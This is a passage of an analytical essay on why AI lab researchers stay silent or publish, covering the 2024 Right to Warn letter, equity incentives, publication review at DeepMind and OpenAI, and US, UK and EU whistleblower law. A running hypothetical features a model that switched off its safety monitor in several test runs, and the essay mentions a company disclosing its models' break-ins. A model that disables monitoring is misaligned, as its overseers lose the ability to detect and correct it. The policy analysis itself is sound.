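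Researchers who leave without speaking out can have other things in common. They may all be waiting for the same tender offer or following the same lawyer's advice. They may all have trusted the same faulty test and left without knowing anything was wrong. In each case, an outsider who treats each person's silence as independent evidence will be far too confident about what their silence shows.

Some researchers who have said nothing in public may also have reported a problem inside their company and stopped there. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) found that half of the whistleblowers in their sample first reported the problem inside their organisation. By their last report, more than 80% had gone outside it.

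### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI told former staff that they were free to criticise it, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, as did two of the seven former ones. The five former employees who gave their names were Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

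Kokotajlo said that the current OpenAI employees who signed the letter withheld their names because they feared retaliation, according to a New York Times story republished by the NZ Herald. Nanda signed openly while employed at Google DeepMind, so a current employee could do so at least there. The letter did not accuse any company by name, so the OpenAI employees' anonymity suggests that even a fairly mild public statement seemed risky to them.

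The signatories argued that AI companies have financial reasons to avoid oversight and know a great deal about their systems' dangers that they don't have to share. Ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, they wrote, because those protections focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to accept four principles:

- The company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
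- It would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It would let current and former staff raise concerns about risks with the public as well as with those bodies, provided they protected trade secrets.
- It would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

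Suppose Halden accepted all four principles. The ban on non-disparagement agreements would let Petra call the chief executive careless about safety, and the anonymous channel would let her report the three bad runs to a regulator. But she could publish those runs only under the last principle, which is by far the most demanding for a company. The signatories accepted that people should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed, and should not release secrets unnecessarily. They did not say who would decide whether the process had failed. If Halden's board read Petra's report and sincerely concluded that the fault in the test explained the runs, she might think the process had failed, and the board might disagree.

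### Why the charges were thin

Journalists who hoped for revelations found few. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published the same day, noted that Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint in the New York Times. Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Microsoft denied the tests had used any OpenAI model.

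Platformer suggested that the charges might "feel so thin" because the signatories' agreements prevented them from saying more, which is probably part of the reason. Former OpenAI staff still had to keep the company's secrets, and current staff could also lose their jobs, so it was easier for them to call OpenAI reckless than to prove it.

They may also have had little to reveal. Kokotajlo thought there was a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, but this was a forecast about systems that nobody had built. He didn't need a secret document to make it, and one might not have made it more convincing. Someone worried mainly about the future could speak freely and still have no scandal to reveal.

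The letter's purpose and signers may also help explain why it didn't list accusations against OpenAI. It asked for new principles for the whole industry, and a list of accusations might have turned that request into a dispute about one company. Two of the signers came from Google DeepMind and could hardly have vouched for a claim about OpenAI's internal security.

At least one signatory had more to say than the letter contained. Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024, so he knew anything he had learned from working there before he signed the letter in June. In September, Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, told a US Senate subcommittee that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. The letter did not include this specific and serious charge.

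The Bing complaint also looks stronger now. In 2024 the public had only one man's account of what he had been told and a company's flat denial. In April 2026, the New Yorker reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the safety board's clearance, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. The New Yorker's reporters had conducted more than 100 interviews and obtained internal documents.

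The signatories probably had some damaging information and were not free to share all of it, but nothing that has emerged suggests they had proof of an imminent disaster. The letter's lack of detail was poor evidence either way, because people would have written in general terms whether they had secrets they couldn't share or no secrets at all.

### What people said after May 2024

After OpenAI released its former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, most of what came out was criticism of its priorities. Saunders told the senators that the company had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour and might miss dangerous abilities in future models. He said the leaders and many researchers of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling much more capable AI, had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. If the agreements had been mainly what was hiding a scandal,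 it should have come out soon after the release.

In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained at OpenAI. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated protest. But he had never signed the exit agreement, so his remarks don't show what releasing people from it achieved. Even in Saunders's case, the effect of the release is hard to separate from the effects of the press attention and the invitation to testify.

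These statements gave the public useful information about staffing, security and management, but no test results or internal risk assessments. That is roughly what the study of corporate news would predict, since OpenAI's confidentiality agreements remained in force. Former staff who still held units also had a financial reason to avoid harming the company. The release was therefore only a partial test of what they knew. A former employee's silence became somewhat more reassuring after May 2024, but less so than the silence of someone who was free to say anything and had nothing to lose.

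### What giving up money proves

Kokotajlo was willing to lose about $1.7 million by refusing to sign, and Jacob Coxon later gave up unvested Anthropic equity. Sacrifices like these make it much harder to dismiss a warning as insincere, because someone who privately thought the company was safe would have little reason to give up so much to say otherwise.

How much a sacrifice proves depends on how much the person loses overall. A founder worth $20 billion would barely notice losing $1.7 million. A critic might also expect something in return, such as a book contract or a job with a campaign group. But Dyck and colleagues found few such benefits for employees who exposed fraud, apart from government rewards. One of their examples is Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy. He tried to profit from his information by betting against the company's shares, and by approaching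 a short seller, a lawyer, a newspaper and the government. He got only a small consulting contract.

Being sincere doesn't make anyone right. People have given away their savings because they sincerely expected the world to end on a particular date. If we already accept that Kokotajlo believed what he said, the fact that he risked $1.7 million rather than $17,000 shows how strongly he believed it, but it isn't new evidence about AI. In 2024 he put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2027 at 50%. We can assess that forecast by examining his reasons and then seeing what happens. Mercenary motives are just as poor a guide to accuracy, so Beatty's wish to be paid has no bearing on whether his information was true.

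A high price for speaking can make warnings less reliable as a group. In the Halden example, when people are free to speak, 180 leavers correctly warn of a problem and 35 raise a false alarm, so 84% of the warnings are right. Under the ban, only 15 warn correctly and 7 raise a false alarm, so 68% are right. Everyone who spoke under the ban took a greater risk, but the ban deterred a larger share of the people who were right. With different numbers, the ban could make warnings more reliable. If only one leaver in a thousand raised a false alarm under the ban, about 96% of the warnings would be right. The result depends on whether people with good evidence are more willing to pay than people with strong convictions, which is not obvious.

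The people who speak are also unlikely to be typical of those who leave. Suppose 100 researchers leave Halden. Ten put the chance of catastrophe at 50% and the other ninety put it at 5%, so the average is 9.5%. If five of the ten and one of the ninety speak publicly, the average estimate the public hears is 42.5%. All six are honest, but a reader who took them as representative would greatly overestimate how worried Halden's former researchers are.

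Beri and Baker found apparently moral motives in at least 87% of their 30 cases, but this may not be true of whistleblowers in general, because they drew the cases from lists of well-known whistleblowers and included only people whose reports had succeeded. They point out that this selection probably affects some of their results, such as the finding that only 13% reported anonymously. By comparison, Dyck and colleagues found that around four in ten employees who exposed frauds had concealed their identity. In 29% of the cases where they knew the employee's identity, there was also a wrongful dismissal lawsuit. They couldn't tell whether the company had dismissed these employees for raising the problem or the employees had exposed it in revenge.

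The public record can also be too reassuring, because the researchers with the best evidence of danger may be the least free to speak. They may work on the most sensitive tests, and so have the most secrets to keep. They may also be senior people with large unvested grants. A junior researcher with savings, no children and a general sense of unease can speak more easily than someone who saw a model switch off its monitor.

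## What publication would pay a researcher and what withholding pays

If a university researcher saw a model switch off its monitor in 3 of 40 runs, she would probably hurry to publish before someone else did. Petra, who made the same discovery at Halden, may be just as honest and just as worried, but her employer rewards her for keeping quiet.

### Credit for being first

Once a university researcher publishes a finding, anyone can use it without paying her. In return she gets priority credit, which helps her win jobs and research money. If she doesn't publish, she gets nothing, and if a rival later announces the same result, she will struggle to prove that she found it first. The sociologist Robert Merton described this system in 1957. Gans, Murray and Stern (2013) summarise his account in *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, writing that scientists publicise their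 findings as quickly as possible but keep no other rights over them.

Scientists therefore have a reason besides generosity to make their findings public. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) treat the rule of priority as an incentive to disclose, in a system where knowledge is a public good. Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, contrast scientists with technologists, who are interested in the income that private owners can draw from a discovery. A researcher can move from one group to the other by changing employer, without changing how she runs experiments.

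Fast disclosure also helps other people find mistakes. David argues in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"* that the progress of knowledge depends on it, because others can then discard unreliable findings and build on those they confirm. If Petra's three runs were public, another laboratory could repeat the test on its own model and perhaps learn within weeks whether the fault explained the result. While the runs stay secret, only Halden's staff, most of whom own Halden shares, can check them.

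The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that competition for credit can spread researchers usefully across a field. If fifty teams are already testing whether models lie to their users, the next team has a better chance of being first if it studies something else, such as whether models sabotage code. At a company, a manager usually chooses which question a team studies.

### The price of permission to publish

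Scientists seem willing to accept lower salaries in exchange for the freedom to publish. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, tried to measure how much less they would accept. He surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral post and compared the job offers each had received. He compared offers to the same person because the ablest scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, which would distort a comparison between people. If one company offers a biologist $100,000 and lets her publish, and another offers her $120,000 and doesn't, her ability can't explain the difference.

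*Scientific workforce*, the economist Heidi Williams's 2015 lecture notes, reports that Stern had data on 164 job offers to 66 people. Comparing offers between people showed slightly higher pay at science-oriented employers, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Stern compared offers to the same person, the science-oriented jobs paid about 20% less. (His estimate was −0.19 on a logarithmic scale, which is closer to 17%.) The pattern held among non-academic jobs, so low university pay alone does not explain it.

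The sample was small, and young biologists two decades ago may have had different tastes from AI researchers today. The study also doesn't show why the biologists valued publishing. As Williams points out, they may have wanted a list of papers to show their next employer. A researcher with that motive might be content to publish about harmless subjects, so a company could satisfy her while withholding the few papers it disliked.

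Equity probably outweighs this preference. Petra's shares vest at $600,000 a year. If her salary is $400,000, moving to a university that matched the salary but paid no equity would cost her 60% of her income, three times the discount Stern found.

### Who chooses the work

Permission to publish is worth less to a researcher who can't choose what to study. In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) take Stern's result as evidence that scientists value control over their work, and ask when an employer should pay to take that control away. In their theory, a scientist who can always choose her own work accepts a basic wage, R. An employer who wants to direct her must pay R + (1 − α)z, where α is the chance that she would choose the employer's preferred work anyway and z is how much she minds doing it when she would not.

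Suppose Petra would work for $300,000 if she were free to choose, that α is one half, and that z is $200,000. She will ask for $400,000 to work under direction. If the work Halden wants has a 10% chance of success, and success is worth $50 million, directing her raises Halden's expected gain by half of $5 million, or $2.5 million, which is far more than the extra $100,000 in pay. If success is worth only $1 million, directing her adds $50,000, which is less than the extra pay, so Halden would do better to let her choose.

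An employer thus has more reason to take control as the possible payoff grows, which normally happens as research gets closer to a product. This fits the recent history of AI companies fairly well, although growing competition would also have led them to take more control.

The theory also gives one reason Halden might never study whether its model would deceive its developers. Aghion and colleagues imagine an idea that could lead to a product in two steps or to something more basic in five. The basic project may be worth doing at university wages but not at company wages, so the company puts all its scientists on the product.

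### Bargaining over disclosure

Gans and colleagues treat publication as something a scientist and her employer negotiate along with her pay, before the research starts. She wants the credit, and the company worries that publishing will help its competitors. When the credit is worth more to her than the company expects to lose from publication, both can gain by agreeing that she will publish and accept a lower salary.

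Suppose a paper on a new training method would bring Petra credit worth $50,000 and cost Halden $30,000 in expected profit. If the two have equal bargaining power, Halden lets her publish and pays her $40,000 less, which leaves each of them $10,000 better off than if the method stayed secret. But if the paper would cost Halden $10 million, no pay cut Petra would accept could make up for the loss, so the method stays secret.

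A patent can make publishing less harmful to a company, because it stops competitors from copying what they read. Gans and colleagues note that companies publish most in industries with strong patents, such as pharmaceuticals. Between 1985 and 1997, scientists at the drug company Merck produced over 10,000 papers, compared with 665 at the chipmaker Intel. An AI company that relies on secrecy to protect its training methods loses that protection when it publishes them.

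Researchers can also stop publishing openly because they expect others to stop. Part of the credit for a paper comes later, when others publish work that cites it. If Petra expects the rest of the industry to stop publishing, she expects fewer citations and has less reason to give up pay for the right to publish. In the theory, the same industry can settle into either openness or secrecy, depending on these expectations.

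The people a dangerous model might harm have no part in this bargain. That hardly matters when the paper describes a training method, but if it describes a model that switched off its monitor, Petra and Halden could reach an agreement that suits them both and leaves the public unaware of the danger.

Gans and colleagues say that paying the scientist in equity would not change their own results. That is reasonable for an agreement made before anyone knows what the research will find. But Petra faces a second decision after seeing the three runs, and by then the value of her shares depends partly on what she does.

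### Publish or withhold

That second decision comes down to a comparison. Petra gains by publishing if

**C + B > E + L + J**

where C is the credit she would receive, B is the benefit to the public as she values it, E is the equity she would expect to lose, L is her expected legal cost and J is the cost of losing her job, apart from the equity. E combines the fall in her shares' value with the unvested shares she would forfeit if Halden dismissed her.

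Suppose half of her 40,000 shares have vested and she expects to stay until the rest do. She values the credit at $100,000 and the public benefit at $50,000, and she thinks the news would cut Halden's share price by 2%. If she publishes without permission, Halden will dismiss her. She will lose $200,000 in salary before she finds another job and face a 10% chance of $500,000 in legal costs.

| | University researcher | Petra, with permission | Petra, without permission |
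|---|---|---|---|
| Credit (C) | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Public benefit (B) | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Lost equity (E) | $0 | $48,000 | $1,224,000 |
| Legal cost (L) | $0 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Lost employment (J) | $0 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Net gain from publishing | $150,000 | $102,000 | −$1,324,000 |

Petra would publish if Halden let her, even though her shares would lose value. But Halden has little reason to let her. A 2% fall would take $1.2 billion off its $60 billion valuation, which is 25,000 times Petra's own loss. The managers who review her paper also probably own more shares than she does. Equity may therefore restrain publication mainly through the people who approve papers, even when the researchers who write them would accept a small loss.

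All these figures are invented, and B could be far larger. Petra would publish without permission if she valued the public benefit at more than about $1.4 million, and someone who thought she could help prevent a catastrophe might well value it that highly.

B is also the part of the comparison that biased judgment would affect, because it depends on what Petra believes. If she persuades herself that the fault in the test explains all three runs, B falls almost to zero.

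### Publication review at Google DeepMind

Companies also have reasons both to publish and to withhold. A paper can impress customers and attract researchers who want to publish, but it can also help competitors, worry investors or give legislators a reason to regulate. We should expect companies to release findings more readily when they are likely to help the company than when they could hurt it.

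In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists described to the newspaper stricter vetting and more bureaucracy meant to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that management sometimes held papers back for up to six months and blocked others entirely. Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides* adds that the delay applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI. One current researcher doubted that the company would now release anything like Google's original paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

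If there is a 10% chance each month that somebody else will publish the same result, a researcher who waits six months has only a 53% chance of still being first. If being first was worth $100,000 to her, the wait reduces its average value to $53,000, even if the company eventually approves the paper.

Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says researchers also told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing poorly. Google has a financial interest in withholding such work. More surprisingly, DeepMind reportedly also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Google may have feared that OpenAI would respond in kind. If companies generally avoid exposing one another's faults, the public loses some of its best-qualified critics, since a rival's researchers have the expertise and no stake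 in the model's success.

DeepMind replied that under its process researchers learn early on which work they can publish, so they don't waste effort, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. The first point is partly right, because people can work more freely when they can predict the rules. But the number of papers doesn't answer the complaint, because a company could publish 500 a year and suppress the five that made its models look bad. However, the accusations come from unnamed scientists, some of whom may just have been disappointed when the company rejected their papers.

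Even a company guarding its commercial lead would have good reasons to publish a project like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins. More than two million researchers have used its second version, and it helped win DeepMind's chief executive a Nobel Prize. Publishing it gave away little that would help a rival build a better chatbot. It therefore seems plausible that DeepMind would release such a project as readily under the new rules, although Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that this was hard to imagine.

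Google was slower to publish safety information about its own chatbot. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that explains how a company built and tested a model. It published a simplified six-page card three weeks later. Google had promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. It called the release a "preview", which may explain part of the delay, but it had already announced that the model beat competitors by "meaningful margins".

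Google has since shown outsiders more, at least in private. Along with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, it let METR test internal models and examine unpublished evidence on whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside a company. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which unpublished evidence METR made public. This gave them much the same control over METR's findings as they have over their own researchers' papers.

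### Departures from OpenAI

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years, first leading its policy research and then advising it on preparing for artificial general intelligence. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that the company's high profile made it hard for him to publish on everything he thought important. He found some limits reasonable and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy, but he wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much".

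Brundage also wanted to be less biased. He wrote that he had tried to be impartial but was sure there had been some bias, and that he found it difficult to judge an organisation while working closely with its people every day. Unlike his first reason, which concerned what he could say, this one concerned what he believed. The admission is unusual, since people in the experiments on bias seldom noticed their own. It also fits the finding that taking a side can distort judgment even when no money is involved, though he accepted that people were right to worry about the industry's financial conflicts of interest.

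His departure was not purely a protest. He said he had finished much of what he set out to do and couldn't say which reason for leaving mattered most, and he still recommended OpenAI as a place to work. He also expected independence to make him more persuasive, because claims that AI is advancing very quickly are "often dismissed as hype when they come from industry". In January 2026 he launched AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

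OpenAI disbanded Brundage's team when he left, as Fortune (2024) reported, and moved its economic research group under a new chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. Eleven months later, the economist Tom Cunningham resigned from that group. In his farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which relays a report in WIRED. At least one other member of the group had left. Unnamed sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing on job losses and preferred positive findings, such as a report that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

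OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the work covered disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff they should talk about hard subjects, but that OpenAI was also "an actor in the world" and people expected it to "take agency for the outcomes".

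Kwon's argument is respectable, since a company that causes a problem should do more than write papers about it. But it sets a higher bar for publication than a university would. An academic economist who finds that AI is destroying jobs has to show only that the finding is correct, while an economist at OpenAI might also have to satisfy people responsible for how the public and legislators react.

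An economist who had worked with OpenAI told WIRED that the company was increasingly publishing work that glorified its own technology. Futurism's *Closed Book* repeats this claim and casts suspicion on a September 2025 report about ChatGPT use that Chatterji led. Yet Cunningham seems to have co-written that report, since his METR staff page, *Tom Cunningham*, lists research on how people use ChatGPT among his work at OpenAI. A favourable study can be sound. Readers have more reason to worry about unfavourable studies that may be missing, which they can't discover by checking the ones OpenAI published.

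Bad news about jobs doesn't always hurt an AI company either. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much of white-collar work. Investors can also read that warning as a sign of how much his product might be worth. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation. We therefore can't assume that a company will withhold every negative finding, or that a company that publishes such findings is acting against its interests.

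Cunningham now works on AI capabilities at METR, including how AI might speed up its own improvement. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for reasons other than their publications, but the dismissals probably did not make their former colleagues more willing to submit papers that could embarrass the company.

### Where secrecy helps and credit misleads

Some findings should stay secret, at least for a while. A paper explaining how to get round Halden's safeguards against biological weapons could earn its author a great deal of credit, but it could also help a terrorist as soon as it appeared. Competition for priority encourages early publication, because a researcher who waits for Halden to fix the weakness may see someone else publish it first. A review that delays her paper until the fix is ready protects the public.

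But the risk of misuse doesn't justify withholding every result. Halden can announce that its safeguards failed in 3 of 40 attempts without explaining how anyone defeated them. If it withholds even the number, the risk of misuse is a poor explanation, and concern for its valuation is a more likely one.

Companies also publish findings that embarrass them, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it disclosed its models' break-ins and its own lapses in monitoring. Such disclosures can benefit a company because they build a reputation for honesty, attract researchers who care about safety and do less damage than a leak. These benefits are no reason to think the disclosures insincere, but they do suggest that a company's financial interest sometimes favours disclosure, particularly when somebody else is likely to reveal the problem anyway.

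Universities do not always favour openness either. Aghion and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of patents granted to university scientists in the United States rose from 500 in 1982 to more than 3,100 in 1998, so academics can have commercial interests too. And because priority credit goes to whoever is first, it gives little reward to a researcher who checks whether the first one was right.

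It also favours striking results. If twenty university teams each test a harmless model, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one team will get one. That team can write an exciting paper, while the others may not bother to report an uneventful test. Halden, on the other hand, might run twenty tests on a dangerous model and publish only the ones the model passed. Someone who read everything published could easily conclude that the harmless model was the dangerous one.

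## Laws and company rules that could reduce the influence

If Petra publishes her three runs without permission, she will probably lose her job and her unvested shares. A law can forbid Halden from firing her for speaking, and Halden can promise not to. Neither would change what she believes about the model, so reducing bias in her judgment requires other remedies, such as changing what she owns or who makes the decision.

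Lawyers call a report a protected disclosure when a law forbids retaliation for it. How much such a law would help Petra depends on whether it covers her, which facts she may reveal, whom she may tell, and whether it overrides a contract that forbids her to speak. A shortcoming in any one of these can make the law useless to her.

### US securities and labour law

Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids any action that impedes someone from telling SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined one, the energy company Monolith Resources, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up any whistleblower award.

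In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI under this rule. In a letter obtained by The Washington Post, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before revealing confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. The allegation about awards looks strong, because the exit release that Vox published contained such a waiver and the SEC had punished Monolith for the same thing. The allegation about consent is harder to assess, because that release let people give information to government agencies, but staff had also signed other agreements. The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so the public may learn the outcome only if the agency brings a case.

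Even a complete victory would have done little for safety researchers. The rule would help Petra if Halden had told investors that its models never interfere with monitoring, because her three runs might then be evidence of fraud. The rule would not help her if she told anyone other than the SEC, or if she reported a danger that Halden hadn't misled anyone about.

Anthropic's staff gained some further protection when the company went public in November 2026. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress, but it too covers only reports of fraud.

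The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their working conditions, including when they take their complaints to the press. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the board that enforces the Act ruled that a Michigan hospital had broken the law merely by offering staff severance agreements with broad bans on disparagement and disclosure. An appeal court upheld the order in 2024 without endorsing all of the board's reasoning, and a later board could return to the more lenient approach that the ruling overturned. The Act does not cover supervisors, who are some of the best-informed people at an AI company. It would protect researchers who complained together about their hours, but probably not if they warned that a model endangered the public.

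### California

California's Silenced No More Act, which took effect in 2022, lets employees who sign separation agreements tell anyone, including a journalist, about conduct at work that they have reason to believe is unlawful. A non-disparagement clause that would stop them is void. The Act also gives departing staff at least five business days to consult a lawyer, which the seven days in OpenAI's old exit papers would normally have satisfied. It does not protect former employees who disclose conduct they have no reason to believe is unlawful.

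SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, protects some warnings about dangers even when no law has been broken. It took effect in January 2026 and covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Their employer may not use a contract to stop them from telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk.

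The law limits both who is protected and which dangers count. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced the number of people eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Petra qualifies because she tests models for dangerous abilities, but a colleague who trains them and overhears something alarming may not, and a contractor would not. The danger must also involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. A researcher who expected a model to help criminals kill ten people would have to rely on other laws, and most states protect only reports of legal violations. New York is an exception, although it too protects reports to managers and public bodies rather than newspapers.

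### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 comes closest to protecting a public warning about a lawful danger. It covers workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if no one is breaking the law. Workers can claim protection most easily if they tell their employer or an approved regulator. A worker who goes to a newspaper must also reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must persuade a tribunal that going public was reasonable. Usually she must also have already reported the problem or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up, though the Act relaxes this condition for exceptionally serious failures. The Act also voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure, so it limits even a lifelong promise like the one in Google DeepMind's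 older contracts.

These conditions leave a worker unsure whether the Act protects her. It applies to a future danger only if the danger is "likely", which an appeal tribunal has taken to mean more probable than not. A researcher who saw a 5% chance of catastrophe might fail that test. She could argue that exposing people to a 5% chance of death already endangers them. That seems right, but she would find out whether a tribunal agreed only after she had lost her job.

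Since August 2026, the European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It covers employees, contractors and former staff, and they cannot sign the protection away. The directive defines a breach broadly, to include conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules as well as illegal conduct. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so releasing a model with a known and uncontrolled danger might be a breach.

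Under the directive, someone who has reported a breach to the authorities may go public if the authorities do not take appropriate action, generally within three months. She may go public at once if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. This sequence is sensible because it gives officials a chance to act without letting them bury the report. But the directive would probably not stop a Californian company from dismissing a Californian employee, and most leading AI researchers work in the United States.

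### The federal proposals

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and contractors throughout the AI industry. It would cover reports of violations of federal law, security weaknesses that might let someone steal an advanced model, and a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. People who reasonably believed what they reported would be protected even if they proved wrong. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or people inside the company with power to act. No contract could waive these rights, and nobody could be forced into arbitration first.

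Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, explain why it matters that the bill covers dangers. They imagine a company whose tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to defeat, publicly misrepresents the tests and releases the model. An inventive prosecutor might identify a crime after a disaster, but an employee would have to decide beforehand whether to report the company's conduct, without knowing whether it was illegal.

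The bill would also make retaliation more expensive. An employee who won her case would get her job back with the same seniority, plus twice her lost pay, damages and legal fees. If Petra earned $400,000 a year and won after two years, the doubled back pay would be $1.6 million. It is less clear whether she would recover her $1.2 million in unvested shares because the bill doesn't mention equity, though a court could restore them as part of her seniority or as another "appropriate remedy". The ban on retaliation also covers the terms of "post-employment", which could prevent a company from excluding a former employee from a tender offer because she had spoken to a regulator.

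Retaliation is often hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Under the burden of proof that the bill adopts from aviation law, an employee would have to show only that their report contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This would make it harder to use a pretext, but a company with a real reason and good records could still win.

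The bill has made little progress. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no action since the Senate referred it to a committee on 15 May 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in support to the chairman of the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, which has jurisdiction over the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the best chance of a vote. To become law, the amendment would have to be included in the final defence act. Grassley's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

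Other proposals from 2026 are weaker on this point. Commentators disagreed about the whistleblower section of the Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it the draft's "best-thought-out provision" because it covered the whole industry and nobody could waive it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the lack of effective protection a serious defect because the draft covered only reports of federal violations, which California already protects. Both descriptions are accurate, but the limit to federal violations matters more for a researcher worried about a lawful release.

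The original version of Trahan's next bill, the FRONTIER Act, left out the whistleblower section. It let anyone report an incident to the government through a confidential channel, but did nothing to stop a company from dismissing an employee who used it. Trahan's summary also listed SB 53 among the state laws the bill would displace, so researchers in California might have lost protection.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major bills that existed by December: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. None has passed. Even groups that want strict regulation have not made whistleblower protection their priority. When Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders in September,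 their minimum demands included binding standards and independent audits, but they listed whistleblower protection among the other measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

### Petra and a lawful release

Suppose Halden decides that the fault in the test explains the three runs, and releases the model without breaking any law. Petra still thinks the model is dangerous and wants to give the results to a newspaper.

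| Law | Does it cover her? | Does a lawful danger count? | May she tell the press? | Is a contrary contract void? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC rule 21F-17 | Yes | No | No, only the SEC | Halden can't use it to stop her telling the SEC |
| US labour law | Yes, unless she is a supervisor | Only if it concerns working conditions | Yes | Largely, under the 2023 ruling |
| Silenced No More Act | Yes, in California | No | Yes | Yes |
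| SB 53 | Yes, because she assesses risk | Yes, if catastrophic | No | Yes |
| UK disclosure act | Only if she works in Britain | Yes | Under strict conditions | Yes |
| EU directive | Probably only if she works in the EU | If it defeats the AI Act's purpose | Under conditions | Yes |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Yes | Yes, if substantial and specific | No | Yes |

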